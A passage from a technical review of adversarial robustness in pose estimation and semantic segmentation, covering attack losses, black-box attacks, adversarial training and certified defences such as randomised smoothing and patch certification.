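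### Sixteen peaks instead of 100,000 pixels

An attacker has to flip most of the pixels in a segmentation model's output, but a person in the MPII dataset has at most 16 labelled joints, and PCKh depends only on the position of each heatmap's peak. To halve the PCKh of a fully visible person, the attacker has to move only eight peaks beyond the PCKh radius.

Suppose a heatmap of 64 by 48 cells for the right wrist has a bump of height 0.50 in the correct place and another of height 0.49 at the left wrist, 15 cells away. Both have a standard deviation of one cell, and the target is a single bump of height 1 at the right wrist. The squared values of a bump of height 1 add up to about $\pi$, so the summed squared error is

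$$\pi\left[(1-0.50)^2+0.49^2\right] \approx 1.54$$

If a perturbation raises the second bump to 0.51, the error becomes

$$\pi\left[(1-0.50)^2+0.51^2\right] \approx 1.60$$

The error has risen by 4%, but the predicted wrist has jumped to the other side of the body. If each cell covers 4 pixels, the wrist has moved 60 pixels, well outside a PCKh radius of 20 pixels. Adding 0.05 to every cell, as in the earlier example, would raise the error more than 100 times as much without moving the predicted wrist.

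The joint stays correct as long as the gap between its peak and the highest cell outside the radius is larger than the fall at the peak plus the rise at any cell outside. In the example, this gap is only 0.01. Adversarial training would have to widen it for joints that are easy to confuse, such as left and right wrists.

The small number of joints also helps the defender. A missed joint has a summed squared error of at least about 0.5, so if the total over all 16 heatmaps stays below 0.5 for every allowed perturbation, the model can't miss any joint. Sixteen otherwise perfect bumps with a height of 0.9 have a total error of $16 \times \pi \times 0.01 \approx 0.50$. Staying below 0.5 is demanding, especially when some joints are hidden, but it looks much more attainable than the average cross-entropy of 0.000007 that the same argument requires for segmentation.

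### How robust are ordinary pose models?

Shah, Jain and colleagues ran what is still the broadest test in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019). They attacked models trained on MPII and COCO, another large dataset of photographs, with budgets from 0.25/255 to 32/255, always using the model's own training loss as the attack loss. They reported relative PCKh, the percentage of its clean score that a model keeps under attack.

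Single-step attacks were much weaker than iterative ones. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, an hourglass network kept about 75% of its PCKh after one step but only about 20% after ten. With 100 steps, every model dropped below 5%. In a user study, participants could see the perturbations at this budget about 48% of the time when comparing the image with the original.

Shah and colleagues concluded that pose models are more robust than segmentation models. Their evidence was that pose models lost about 30% of their PCKh under single-step attacks, while segmentation models lost about 80% of their IoU. This is weak support, because single-step results are a poor guide to the robustness of a model that fails at 100 steps. Shah and colleagues also acknowledged that PCKh is more lenient than IoU.

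Their other main finding was that heatmap models resist better than direct regression, in which a network outputs joint coordinates as numbers. These are the results for ten steps at 8/255:

| Model | Output | Relative PCKh (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DLCM, which also models limbs | Heatmaps | 21.6 |
| Hourglass network, 8 stages | Heatmaps | 18.5 |
| ResNet, no ImageNet pre-training | Heatmaps | 17.3 |
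| Hourglass network, 2 stages | Heatmaps | 15.6 |
| DeepPose, on a ResNet | Coordinates | 6.8 |

The ResNet and DeepPose rows are the fairest comparison because the two models share a backbone design, though DeepPose started from ImageNet weights. But the attacks on them used different losses. Raising a regression loss moves the predicted joints, because the loss measures how far the coordinates are from the truth, but raising the squared error of a heatmap may not move them. Shah and colleagues suggested this as a reason for the difference in robustness. If they are right, part of the heatmap models' advantage comes from a badly chosen attack loss, and an attacker could remove that part by choosing a better one. The advantage had mostly gone after 100 steps anyway.

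Some joints are much easier to move than others. Across six models, untargeted attacks left the neck with an average of 35% of its clean score and the hips with 3%. Shah and colleagues think this is because the models train on crops in which the head is nearly always in about the same place. *Body Shape Privacy in Images* (2019), which used perturbations to hide single joints from a detector, also found the head and shoulders harder to remove. A hardened model could therefore have a respectable average PCKh and still fail to locate the legs.

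An attacker can reuse one perturbation across many photographs. Shah and colleagues computed a single "universal" perturbation for each network, with a budget of 16/255, and added it to images they had not used to compute it. On average, the networks kept 9.9% of their clean PCKh, about as little as under a ten-step attack on each image. The perturbations for heatmap models, when magnified, look like arms and legs scattered over the picture. Many perturbations also work on other networks, so they are a useful black-box check for a defence that might be masking its gradients.

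Attacks can also make systems that handle several people predict far too many. A bottom-up model, which finds all the joints in an image and then groups them into people, predicted about two people per image on clean photographs and 119 under a ten-step attack at 8/255. In a 3D model, attacking only the part that estimates depth raised the mean joint error from 60 to 360 millimetres, about the level of an untrained network.

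Shah and colleagues tested only defences that need little computation. Smoothing the image helped, and so did mirroring it. Perturbations that had left a network with 5–10% of its clean score left it with 70–75% after mirroring. However, universal perturbations did just as much damage after mirroring, and an attacker who knows that the defender mirrors the image can compute the perturbation for the mirrored version.

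### Steps, loss or budget?

A 100-step attack using the Houdini loss brought an hourglass network's PCKh almost to zero, while one using squared error brought it down only to about 24. Shah and colleagues also used squared error for 100 steps against an hourglass network, but they broke it almost completely. The number of steps can't explain the difference between these two squared-error results, although it does explain why Shah and colleagues' one-step and ten-step attacks looked weak.

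The most likely explanation is perturbation size. In the Houdini experiments, the final squared-error perturbation typically changed pixel values by about 2.4 on the 255 scale, assuming the experiments used pixel values from 0 to 1. Shah and colleagues let every pixel value change by up to 8, and each step changed it by about 3 to 4. With this larger limit, even an inefficient loss eventually moves the peaks.

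Within the Houdini experiments, however, the two attacks differed only in their loss, so the loss must explain that gap. The two studies are consistent if the loss matters most when the attacker can make only small changes or has little time. Segmentation shows the same pattern, since attacks using any reasonable loss destroy an ordinary model's accuracy at 8/255. But neither pose study compared Houdini with squared error at a fixed limit per pixel.

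Later attacks also suggest that the choice of target matters. In *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors* (2023), an attack that works through one type of keypoint at a time succeeded on every COCO test image, while baselines built on single-step and PGD attacks had much lower success rates. *Imperceptible Local Adversarial Attacks on Human Pose Estimation* notes that attacks on pose usually need fairly large perturbations. Its attack avoids this by finding the regions that matter most and perturbing only those.

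### Black-box attacks on pose metrics

A black-box attacker has no gradients, so it doesn't matter that the metric has none either. Mroczek and Kepski (2026), in *A Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Human Pose Estimation*, use this to attack object keypoint similarity (OKS), the standard score on COCO, directly:

$$\text{OKS} = \frac{\sum_i m_i \exp\left(-\dfrac{d_i^2}{2s^2\kappa_i^2}\right)}{\sum_i m_i}$$

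Here $d_i$ is the distance between two positions for joint $i$, $s$ is the person's size, $\kappa_i$ is a tolerance for that type of joint, and $m_i$ is 1 if the joint is visible and 0 otherwise. The attack compares the poses predicted for the perturbed and clean video frames, so the attacker doesn't need the true labels.

The attacker starts from strong random noise. In each of 15 rounds, they query the model on 30 random changes that keep the noise at the same overall size, and keep the one that gives the lowest OKS. A small further step then adjusts the size. The attack on each frame starts from the perturbation found for the previous frame, and the score gives a weight of 0.1 to similarity with the previous frame's pose. An attack can take up to 902 queries per frame.

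Mroczek and Kepski attacked four models on part of Penn Action, a dataset of sports videos. They also passed the resulting poses to PoseC3D, a model that recognises actions from joint positions, to see how much the pose errors affected action recognition. The noise in the last column had the same limit and number of queries as the attacks.

| Pose model | Fall in OKS | Action accuracy, clean (%) | Under attack (%) | With random noise (%) |
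|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.132 | 79.0 | 72.9 | 78.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.149 | 73.5 | 66.3 | 72.4 |
| YOLO-Pose M | 0.080 | 76.8 | 69.9 | 72.5 |
| YOLO-Pose S | 0.115 | 71.7 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

The attack clearly beats random noise, but it is far weaker than a white-box attack. The reported image distortion corresponds to a typical change of 7.6 to 8.7 on the 255 scale, and it lowered the OKS of the two top-down models (the first two rows) by only 18% and 22%. The comparison with random noise doesn't show how much the attacker gains from using OKS. To measure that, Mroczek and Kepski would have had to run the same search with another score, such as bounding-box overlap.

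For a defender, Mroczek and Kepski's most useful result is that much of the damage came through the person detector. Top-down models first find a box around each person and then look for joints inside it. When the ResNet-50 model received the true boxes, its OKS fell by 0.041 instead of 0.132, so the detector accounted for more than two thirds of the damage. For MobileNetV2 it accounted for about half. Hardening only the joint network would leave the detector vulnerable. They didn't test any defence.

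They cite two other attacks from 2026. *Transferable adversarial attacks on human pose estimation*, by Chen and colleagues, uses regularisation and pruning to make perturbations work better across models. Mu and colleagues describe a white-box attack that uses OKS. This attack sounds closer to the test a hardened pose model would need.

### AdvMix trains against a different kind of adversary

AdvMix sounds like adversarial training for pose, and in a sense it is, but the adversary is much more limited than PGD. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *When Human Pose Estimation Meets Robustness*, wanted models that cope with noise, blur, bad weather and compression. They make two altered versions of each training image. One method, Grid-Mask, hides a pattern of squares, and the other, AutoAugment, applies a mixture of standard image edits. A second network then decides, pixel by pixel, how to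 mix the original $I$ with the altered versions $O_1(I)$ and $O_2(I)$:

$$I_{\text{mix}} = M_0 \odot I + M_1 \odot O_1(I) + M_2 \odot O_2(I)$$

The weights $M$ at each pixel add up to 1, and $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mixing network is trained to raise the squared error of the heatmaps, and the pose model is trained to lower it. An extra term keeps the pose model's output close to an ordinary model's output on clean images.

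Wang and colleagues tested AdvMix on 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. For bottom-up models, it raised average precision under corruption from 39.9 to 45.4, and performance on clean images stayed the same or improved slightly. The gain carried over to blur, which the model hadn't seen in training.

The model may still be vulnerable to an optimised perturbation. The mixing network can only produce pixel values between those of the three versions, so it can't change a pixel where they agree. PGD can move every pixel value up or down within the budget, in whatever pattern best fools the model. Corruptions like blur also aren't chosen to shift the predicted position of a particular wrist. Shah and colleagues found that a flipped perturbation loses most of its effect, which shows how much an attack depends on its exact pattern.

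### Adversarial training for hands and X-rays

*Improving Robustness for Pose Estimation via Stable Heatmap Regression* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) used adversarial training only as a baseline. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a small network on two hand-pose datasets with the method of Mądry and colleagues. This lowered its score on clean images by about one point, on a measure that averages the percentage of correct keypoints over many distance thresholds. They didn't state the perturbation budget, and they tested the network only against corruptions such as blur and speckle noise, so they didn't measure its robustness to attack.

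Their own method is meant to make heatmap peaks more stable. They noticed that the Gaussian used as a target makes the top two values in a heatmap almost equal. With a steeper target and a new loss, the average gap between them grew from 0.048 to 0.099 on one dataset and from 0.055 to 0.203 on the other. The second-highest cell is often right next to the highest, where PCKh would still count the joint as correct, so widening this gap doesn't necessarily protect the joint. The new loss also changes the scale of the heatmap, and a gap twice as large doesn't help if the attacker can move the values twice as far.

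The best evidence comes from medical imaging. Ma and Liang (2022), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training to Improve Adversarial Robustness of DNNs*, trained a heatmap network to find 19 anatomical landmarks on head X-rays. The task is easier than body pose in one way, because every X-ray shows the same view of the same structures. Their training loss averages the losses on the clean image and a copy perturbed with PGD. They limited the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation instead of the change to each pixel, which lets an attacker concentrate the change around a few landmarks.

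The defended models were trained with fixed perturbation budgets of 1, 3 and 5, and also with a budget that adapts to each image. The adaptive budget grows as long as the loss on the perturbed image stays close to clean levels, and otherwise stops growing or shrinks. Under a 100-step PGD attack with a budget of 2, the undefended model's average error was 32.8 mm, while the defended models' errors were about 2.4 to 2.5 mm. On clean X-rays, the error rose from 1.62 mm to between 1.77 and 2.18 mm, depending on the training.

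That is a large gain for a small loss in clean accuracy. The images are 200 by 160 pixels, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 2 allows a typical change of about 2.9 per pixel on the 255 scale. But the tests used standard PGD and a similar ten-step attack, neither of which was designed to push landmarks as far as possible. The training also gave clean and perturbed images equal weight. Segmentation models trained that way also looked robust until Halmosi and colleagues attacked them with several losses. The X-ray models faced many more attack steps than the early segmentation models, which makes a similar collapse less likely but doesn't rule it out.

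| Training | Task | Training perturbation | Cost on clean images | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvMix | Body pose | Mixtures of edited images | None or a slight gain | 15 kinds of corruption |
| Baseline in Zhang and colleagues | Hand pose | PGD, budget not stated | About 1 point | Five kinds of corruption |
| Ma and Liang | X-ray landmarks | PGD, fixed or adaptive budget | 0.15 to 0.56 mm | 100-step PGD |

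For rigid objects, the published work mostly covers attacks and their detection. *Adversarial samples for deep monocular 6D object pose estimation* (2022) fooled all three main types of network that estimate an object's position and orientation, and left improving their robustness to future work. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection for Deep Learning based Relative Pose Estimation* (2023) studies spacecraft approaching one another. Its detector caught 99% of attacked synthetic images and 96% of attacked laboratory images, but the attacks were single-step, and detecting an attack doesn't recover the correct pose.

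### What should carry over from segmentation

Starting from a robust classifier is the most promising idea to borrow. Many heatmap models already take their backbone from an ImageNet classifier, so a developer could swap in an adversarially trained one without changing anything else. Shah and colleagues found that even ordinary ImageNet pre-training made a heatmap model more robust, bringing the ResNet in the table above almost level with DLCM. PIR-AT's gains came from robust pre-training, which nobody seems to have tried for pose.

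Training a robust pose model should also require enough attack steps. Shah and colleagues often needed about 100 steps to break a pose model completely, while earlier work had found about ten sufficient for classifiers at 8/255. A two- or three-step inner attack may therefore be even further from the worst case for pose than for segmentation. A better inner loss could close some of that gap, as SegPGD did when training used few steps.

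The losses themselves need redesigning. Class weights have no role, because PCKh counts every joint equally. The natural replacement for a pixel's margin is, for joint $j$ with heatmap $H_j$,

$$M_j = \max_{q\ \text{outside the radius}} H_j(q) \;-\; \max_{q\ \text{inside the radius}} H_j(q)$$

The joint is wrong when $M_j$ is positive and correct when it is negative, so for a single joint, making $M_j$ positive is exactly the attacker's goal. $M_j$ is close to the margin inside Houdini, but without the factor that makes the gradient vanish at confident joints. An attacker would still have to combine 16 margins into one loss, though this should be far easier than balancing 100,000 pixels. The attacker could also drop joints that have already moved, with the same risk that they move back.

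Combining several attacks is also simpler for pose estimation than for segmentation. SEA needs a greedy search over the whole test set to find the worst mIoU. PCKh is an average over labelled joints, so the evaluator can keep whichever attack leaves the fewest correct joints in each image, which gives the true worst case for that set of attacks.

Robustness scores for segmentation models don't carry over to pose estimators, since 60% mIoU and 60% PCKh describe very different failures. They also don't cover the person detector, which needs its own adversarial training and its own test. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) instead tries to prove that keypoints stay in place, a guarantee that wouldn't depend on the attacker's choice of loss.

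## Can any defence promise protection whatever loss the attacker uses?

Some defences can, but so far only against perturbations that are very small or confined to a small part of the image. They provide a certificate, which is a proof that no perturbation within a given size limit can change a prediction, so the attacker's loss makes no difference. The robustness figures for adversarially trained models, by contrast, come from running attacks, so a better attack loss could lower them.

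### From certified pixels to metrics

Certification methods for segmentation usually produce a map of the pixels whose labels an attack can't change. This map directly limits how far an attack can lower pixel accuracy. Suppose an image has 90 background and 10 object pixels, and a method certifies correct labels for 80 of the background pixels and 8 of the object pixels. In the worst case, the other 12 are all wrong, so accuracy is at least 0.88. The object's IoU is then $8/(10+10)=0.40$ and the background's is $80/(90+2)=0.87$, so mIoU is at least 0.63.

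The bound on mIoU gets much weaker with many classes. Let class $c$ have $N_c$ true pixels, of which $C_c$ have a certified correct label, and let $U_c$ be the number of other pixels that an attack might turn into class $c$. Then

$$\text{IoU}_c \ge \frac{C_c}{N_c+U_c}$$

If a class covers 1% of an image and 37% of the image is uncertified, the bound is only $1/(1+37)$, or 0.03, even when every pixel of the class is certified. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) call such bounds vacuous and report certified recall, $C_c/N_c$, which ignores false positives.

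The bound is so weak partly because it counts each uncertified pixel as a false positive for every class, although a pixel can have only one label. An evaluator could tighten it by giving each uncertified pixel a single wrong label and finding the combination of labels that lowers mIoU most. Yatsura and colleagues left better bounds to future work.

### Randomised smoothing

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted a certification technique from image classification. They make many copies of an image, add random noise to each, segment them all, and take the most common class at each pixel. A small perturbation barely changes the mix of noisy images, so it can change a pixel's predicted class in only a few copies.

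The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If a class wins more than a share $\tau$ of all possible votes at a pixel, then after a perturbation $\delta$ its share is still more than

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and $\|\delta\|_2$ is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. The class keeps its majority as long as this length is below the certified radius

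$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.75$, the radius is $0.25\times0.674=0.17$.

Nobody can count all possible votes, so the method, called SegCertify, estimates them from a sample:

1. Segment 10 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class at each pixel.
2. Segment 100 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class. New copies are necessary because the ones that suggested the class would bias the count in its favour.
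3. For each pixel, test whether the class's true share could be 75% or less.
4. Tighten the tests to allow for the number of pixels.
5. Label the pixels that pass and abstain from the rest.

The correction in step 4 matters because a Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels. If every test had a 0.1% chance of wrongly passing a pixel, an image could have about 2,100 false certificates. Fischer and colleagues keep the chance of any false certificate in an image to 0.1%. The simplest way to do this is to divide the 0.1% by the number of pixels. A pixel tested alone would need 89 of the 100 votes to pass, but dividing the limit raises this to 98. Fischer and colleagues use the Holm correction, which relaxes the requirement as more pixels pass, though this made little difference in most of their tests.

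Abstaining on a few unstable pixels keeps them from invalidating the whole result. A method that had to certify every pixel would fail on any image with a single pixel whose label fluctuates, and labels often fluctuate at the border between two objects.

The guarantee is slightly weaker than Fischer and colleagues state. Their theorem is that the output at a certified pixel stays the same, but they prove only that the most common class keeps more than half the votes. Its share can fall below the 75% threshold, so if the operator applies that threshold to the attacked image, the attacker may turn a certified label into an abstention, but can't turn it into a different label.

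The table gives results for 100 Cityscapes images, with accuracy, mIoU and abstentions in per cent. In the quarter-scale rows, the model segments a copy of each image shrunk to a quarter of its width and height, and the output is scaled back up.

| Model | Scale | Noise σ | Radius | Accuracy | mIoU | Abstained | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Full | none | none | 97 | 81 | 0 | 0.5 |
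| Trained on noise | Full | none | none | 91 | 57 | 0 | 0.5 |
| SegCertify | Full | 0.25 | 0.17 | 88 | 59 | 11 | 93 |
| SegCertify | Full | 0.50 | 0.34 | 34 | 6 | 40 | 92 |
| SegCertify | Quarter | 0.50 | 0.34 | 82 | 43 | 13 | 71 |
| SegCertify | Quarter | 0.50 | 0.82 | 77 | 38 | 20 | 230 |

At a radius of 0.17, SegCertify certifies correct labels for 88% of pixels, nine points below the ordinary model's accuracy. It takes about 180 times as long as the ordinary model, although Fischer and colleagues did little to optimise their code. The larger radius in the last row requires a 95% share of the votes, which takes 500 noisy copies. Pascal Context, a dataset of everyday scenes with 59 classes in this test, is harder. At a radius of 0.17 and full scale, certified accuracy is 55% and mIoU is 22%, compared with 77% and 42% for an ordinary model.

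The accuracy column is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, but the mIoU column isn't. When SegCertify abstains on a pixel, the pixel counts as a miss for its true class but not as a false positive for any other class. This is probably why smoothing appears to raise mIoU from 57% to 59%. Under attack, some of the abstained pixels could take a wrong label and lower another class's IoU.

### How small are these perturbations?

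Attacks on segmentation models usually limit the change to each pixel value, whereas smoothing limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values. If each one changes by 8/255, the length is

$$\sqrt{786{,}432}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 27.8$$

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual in this research, that length is about 160 times SegCertify's radius of 0.17 and 34 times its largest radius of 0.82. Full Cityscapes images have eight times as many values, so the same budget allows a length of 78.7, which makes both ratios nearly three times as large.

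A perturbation of length 0.82 spread evenly over a Cityscapes image changes each value by 0.08 on the 0–255 scale, which is too little for an ordinary image file to store. An attacker could instead use the same length to change only 683 of the image's 6.3 million values, each by 8 on that scale.

Adding more noise can't close the gap. With a 95% share of the votes, a radius of 27.8 would need $\sigma\approx17$, so the noise would typically be about 17 times the whole range of pixel values. At full scale, accuracy already falls to 34% with $\sigma=0.5$. Requiring a larger share of the votes increases the radius only slowly, and even a 99.999% share gives a radius of $4.3\sigma$.

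SegCertify's 88% is therefore not comparable with the 71.7% accuracy that the best PIR-AT model kept under SEA at 8/255. The certified figure holds for any attack loss, but only for tiny perturbations. PIR-AT has been tested against much larger perturbations, but only with specific attack losses.

### One perturbation for every pixel

SegCertify checks each pixel separately, as if the attacker could choose a new perturbation for every one. A real attacker has to use the same perturbation for them all, which can only leave more labels intact:

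$$\min_{\delta}\sum_a \mathbb{1}(\text{label } a \text{ stays}) \;\ge\; \sum_a \min_{\delta}\,\mathbb{1}(\text{label } a \text{ stays})$$

A collective certificate uses the left-hand side. Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* that this gains nothing if every pixel's certificate depends only on the perturbation's length, because one long enough perturbation then exceeds all the certified radii at once. The certificates must also account for where the image is changed.

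An earlier version from 2021 did this for models in which each output depends on a small region of the input. If two pixels depend on separate regions, the attacker has to divide the perturbation between them. Most segmentation models use the whole image, but nearby parts often matter more. Schuchardt and colleagues therefore divide the image into a grid and smooth each cell's output with its own noise pattern, weak in and around the cell and stronger further away. Weak noise nearby preserves the detail that the model needs most. For a pixel whose class wins a share $q$ of the votes, the certificate holds as long as

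$$\sum_d \frac{\delta_d^2}{\sigma_d^2} < \left(\Phi^{-1}(q)\right)^2$$

where $\delta_d$ is the change to input value $d$ and $\sigma_d$ is the noise there. Changes far from the pixel count for less because the noise is stronger.

A linear program then finds how the attacker could divide the perturbation to break as many certificates as possible. Suppose the perturbation can have a total squared length of at most 1 across the two halves of an image. The certificate for a pixel on the left breaks when the squared length on the left plus a tenth of that on the right reaches 0.8. The same rule applies to a pixel on the right, with the sides swapped. The attacker can break either certificate alone by putting 0.8 on its side, so separate checks certify neither pixel. Breaking both would take a total of $1.6/1.1\approx1.45$, which exceeds the limit. At least one of the two labels must therefore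 stay unchanged, though nobody can tell in advance which.

This bounds the number of correct pixels. Running the calculation on one class's pixels also bounds that class's recall. The calculation doesn't account for false positives, so bounding mIoU remains a problem.

Schuchardt and colleagues tested the method on 100 half-size PASCAL VOC images. For one localised model, separate checks certified no pixels beyond a radius of 0.45. The linear program raised that limit to 1.15, still far below 27.8. The method also needed a lot of computation, because each of the 15 grid cells required its own 10,240 noisy images. When SegCertify used the same total of 153,600 images, it mostly did better, except among some of the models with the highest mIoU. Schuchardt and colleagues conclude that their segmentation network wasn't local enough to make up for having fewer samples per cell.

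### Coarser labels

Many pixels fail certification because the model's votes across noisy copies of the image split between similar classes. If the model labels a pixel "car" in 55 of 100 copies and "truck" in the other 45, SegCertify abstains, although every vote is for some kind of vehicle. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) certifies the label "vehicle" in such cases.

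AdaptiveCertify uses an initial set of noisy copies to compare the average probabilities of the top two classes at each pixel. The closer these two averages are, the coarser the label it tries to certify. It then counts votes for that label on new noisy copies and tests those votes as SegCertify does, so the radius stays the same.

On Cityscapes, this reduced abstentions from 7.3% to 5.2% of pixels. On COCO-Stuff-10K, which has 171 classes and so more ways for votes to split, they fell from 21.7% to 14.2%. Object borders were harder for both methods, which left 19.3% and 13.7% of border pixels uncertified on Cityscapes.

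A coarse label is worth less, so Anani and colleagues score it by how much it narrows down the possible classes. A correct label that covers $G$ of the $K$ classes earns

$$1-\frac{\log G}{\log K}$$

Under this formula, a label that covers 4 of Cityscapes' 19 classes would score 0.53, compared with 1 for an exact label. The average score rose only from 0.89 to 0.90 on Cityscapes and from 0.52 to 0.54 on COCO-Stuff-10K. The extra certificates may still be useful for a driving system that only needs to identify drivable areas. They do little to protect mIoU, because an attack can still change a pixel certified as "vehicle" from "car" to "truck".

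### Patches

An attacker who puts a printed sticker in a scene can completely change the pixels it covers but no others. Yatsura and colleagues certify segmentation models against patches of a known maximum size, whatever their position or content. Their method, Demasked Smoothing, hides parts of the image, fills the gaps with an inpainting model, and segments the results. It works with any segmentation model without retraining.

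The method recovers the correct label by making five versions of the image, each showing a different fifth of its columns, and taking a vote on each pixel's label. The columns are as wide as the largest allowed patch, so a patch can overlap at most two neighbouring columns and affect at most two versions. If a pixel gets the same label in all five versions of the clean image, it still gets that label in at least three after an attack, which is enough to win the vote.

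Yatsura and colleagues also offer a weaker guarantee, called certified detection. They hide one vertical strip of the image at a time, with enough overlap that every allowed patch fits entirely within at least one strip. A pixel's label is certified only if every masked version gives the same label as the original image. An attack then either leaves that pixel's label unchanged or causes a disagreement, which triggers an alert.

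| ADE20K | Recovery, 0.5% patch | Detection, 1% patch |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pixels with a certificate (%) | 46.2 | 63.6 |
| mIoU on clean images (%) | 24.9 | 53.1 |
| Certified recall, all classes (%) | 13.0 | 32.6 |
| Certified recall, large classes (%) | 41.3 | 57.3 |
| Correct pixels with a false alert (%) | none | 20.0 |

Recovery more than halves the mIoU on clean images, because every masked version of the image hides four fifths of it. Detection leaves the model's output unchanged, but a fifth of correctly labelled pixels set off an alert when there is no attack. Certified recall is much lower over all classes than over large ones such as road and sky. This is partly unavoidable, since a patch can cover a small object completely.

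These certificates allow much larger changes than smoothing does. A patch covering 0.5% of a 512 by 512 image contains about 1,311 pixels. If every colour value in the patch changes from 0 to 1, the perturbation's length is about 63, compared with 27.8 for an 8/255 attack. But the guarantee doesn't cover an 8/255 attack, because a perturbation spread over the whole image would affect all five versions.

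### Certified keypoints

For keypoints, the published proofs cover narrower sets of changes. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* treats each heatmap cell as a class and checks every keypoint separately. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) checks the keypoints together, which lets one keypoint move a little further if the others stay close to their places.

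Their test network finds 23 points on a parked aircraft in 64 by 64 images. The possible inputs are all blends of an original photograph and up to four altered copies, for instance with people or vehicles pasted in. The proof works as follows:

1. Compute a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce from these blends.
2. Translate the allowed error in the aircraft's estimated position and orientation into a joint limit on the 23 keypoint errors, using a linear approximation.
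3. Use a mixed-integer linear program to search the set for heatmaps whose peaks break that limit.

If the search proves that no such heatmaps exist, the keypoints are certified. If it finds some, the result is inconclusive, because the set also contains heatmaps that the network can't produce.

The loosest tolerance allows a rotation error of 10 degrees about each axis. The table shows how the percentage of certified photographs changes as the tolerance shrinks.

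| Tolerance | One copy, object off the aircraft: joint | Separate | Four copies, objects on the aircraft: joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.5 | 47.5 | 51.6 | 31.0 |
| Half | 99.0 | 0 | 46.8 | 0 |
| One fifth | 71.6 | 0 | 20.9 | 0 |
| One tenth | 10.3 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 |

Checking the keypoints jointly makes a large difference, since checking them separately certifies nothing once the tolerance is halved. The low figures at the strictest tolerance are probably due more to the proof method than to the network. With one object off the aircraft, testing 100 random blends per photograph found no failure in 88.7% of cases, but the proof succeeded in only 10.3%. Random blends can miss the worst case, so the true share of cases without a failure lies between these two figures.

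Luo and Liu also certified brightness shifts of up to 2 on the 255 scale and contrast shifts of up to 1%, with similar success. But an attacker who can only choose a brightness level or the proportions of a blend is far weaker than one using PGD, who can change each of the 12,288 values in a 64 by 64 colour image independently. The work therefore gives no protection against attacks like Houdini, and it doesn't cover human pose.

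A certificate for human pose would have one clear advantage over those for segmentation, because PCKh is an average over joints. If 12 of 16 joints provably stay within the PCKh radius, the score for that person is at least 75%. Median smoothing, which Fischer and colleagues mention and other researchers have used to certify object detectors, could supply such proofs. A developer could take the median of each joint's coordinates over many noisy copies of the image and calculate how far a perturbation could move it. The certified perturbations would probably be about as small as they are for segmentation.

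### Defences without a guarantee

Some developers try to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the model. But an attacker can treat the denoiser as the first layers of the network and compute gradients through both. The autoencoder and Wiener-filter defences mentioned earlier faced only limited attacks.

Denoising is more useful when combined with smoothing. The smoothing guarantee holds for any model, including one with a denoiser in front, so a better denoiser can improve the votes without weakening the proof. Fischer and colleagues shrank the noisy images, a simple form of denoising that averages out some of the noise. With $\sigma=0.5$, certified accuracy was 34% at full scale and 82% at quarter scale. An attacker who knows about the shrinking can't break the guarantee, because the proof covers every perturbation within the radius.

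Another approach is to compare the outputs of several models or tasks and raise an alarm when they conflict. A depth map might show a flat road where the segmentation shows a building, for example. An attacker who knows about the check can add it to the attack loss. If $D$ measures the disagreement, they maximise

$$L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-\lambda D(x+\delta)$$

and adjust $\lambda$ until the alarm stays silent. A detection rate measured on ordinary PGD images therefore doesn't show how the detector would do against this attacker. The spacecraft detector described earlier, for instance, faced only single-step attacks. Yatsura and colleagues' detector also looks for disagreement, but its guarantee holds even if the attacker knows all the masks, because one of them always hides the patch.

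Multi-task training teaches one network several tasks, such as segmentation and depth, using shared features. The hope is that a perturbation that damages one task will work against damaging the others. If the gradients of $M$ task losses are equally long and at right angles to each other, their average is $1/\sqrt{M}$ times as long as each gradient, or half as long with four tasks. That makes it harder to damage all the tasks at once. But an attacker who only wants to ruin the segmentation can ignore the other losses, and the argument then fails. The extra tasks would help only if they made the shared features more stable. To test this, a developer would have to attack the segmentation output alone with several losses.
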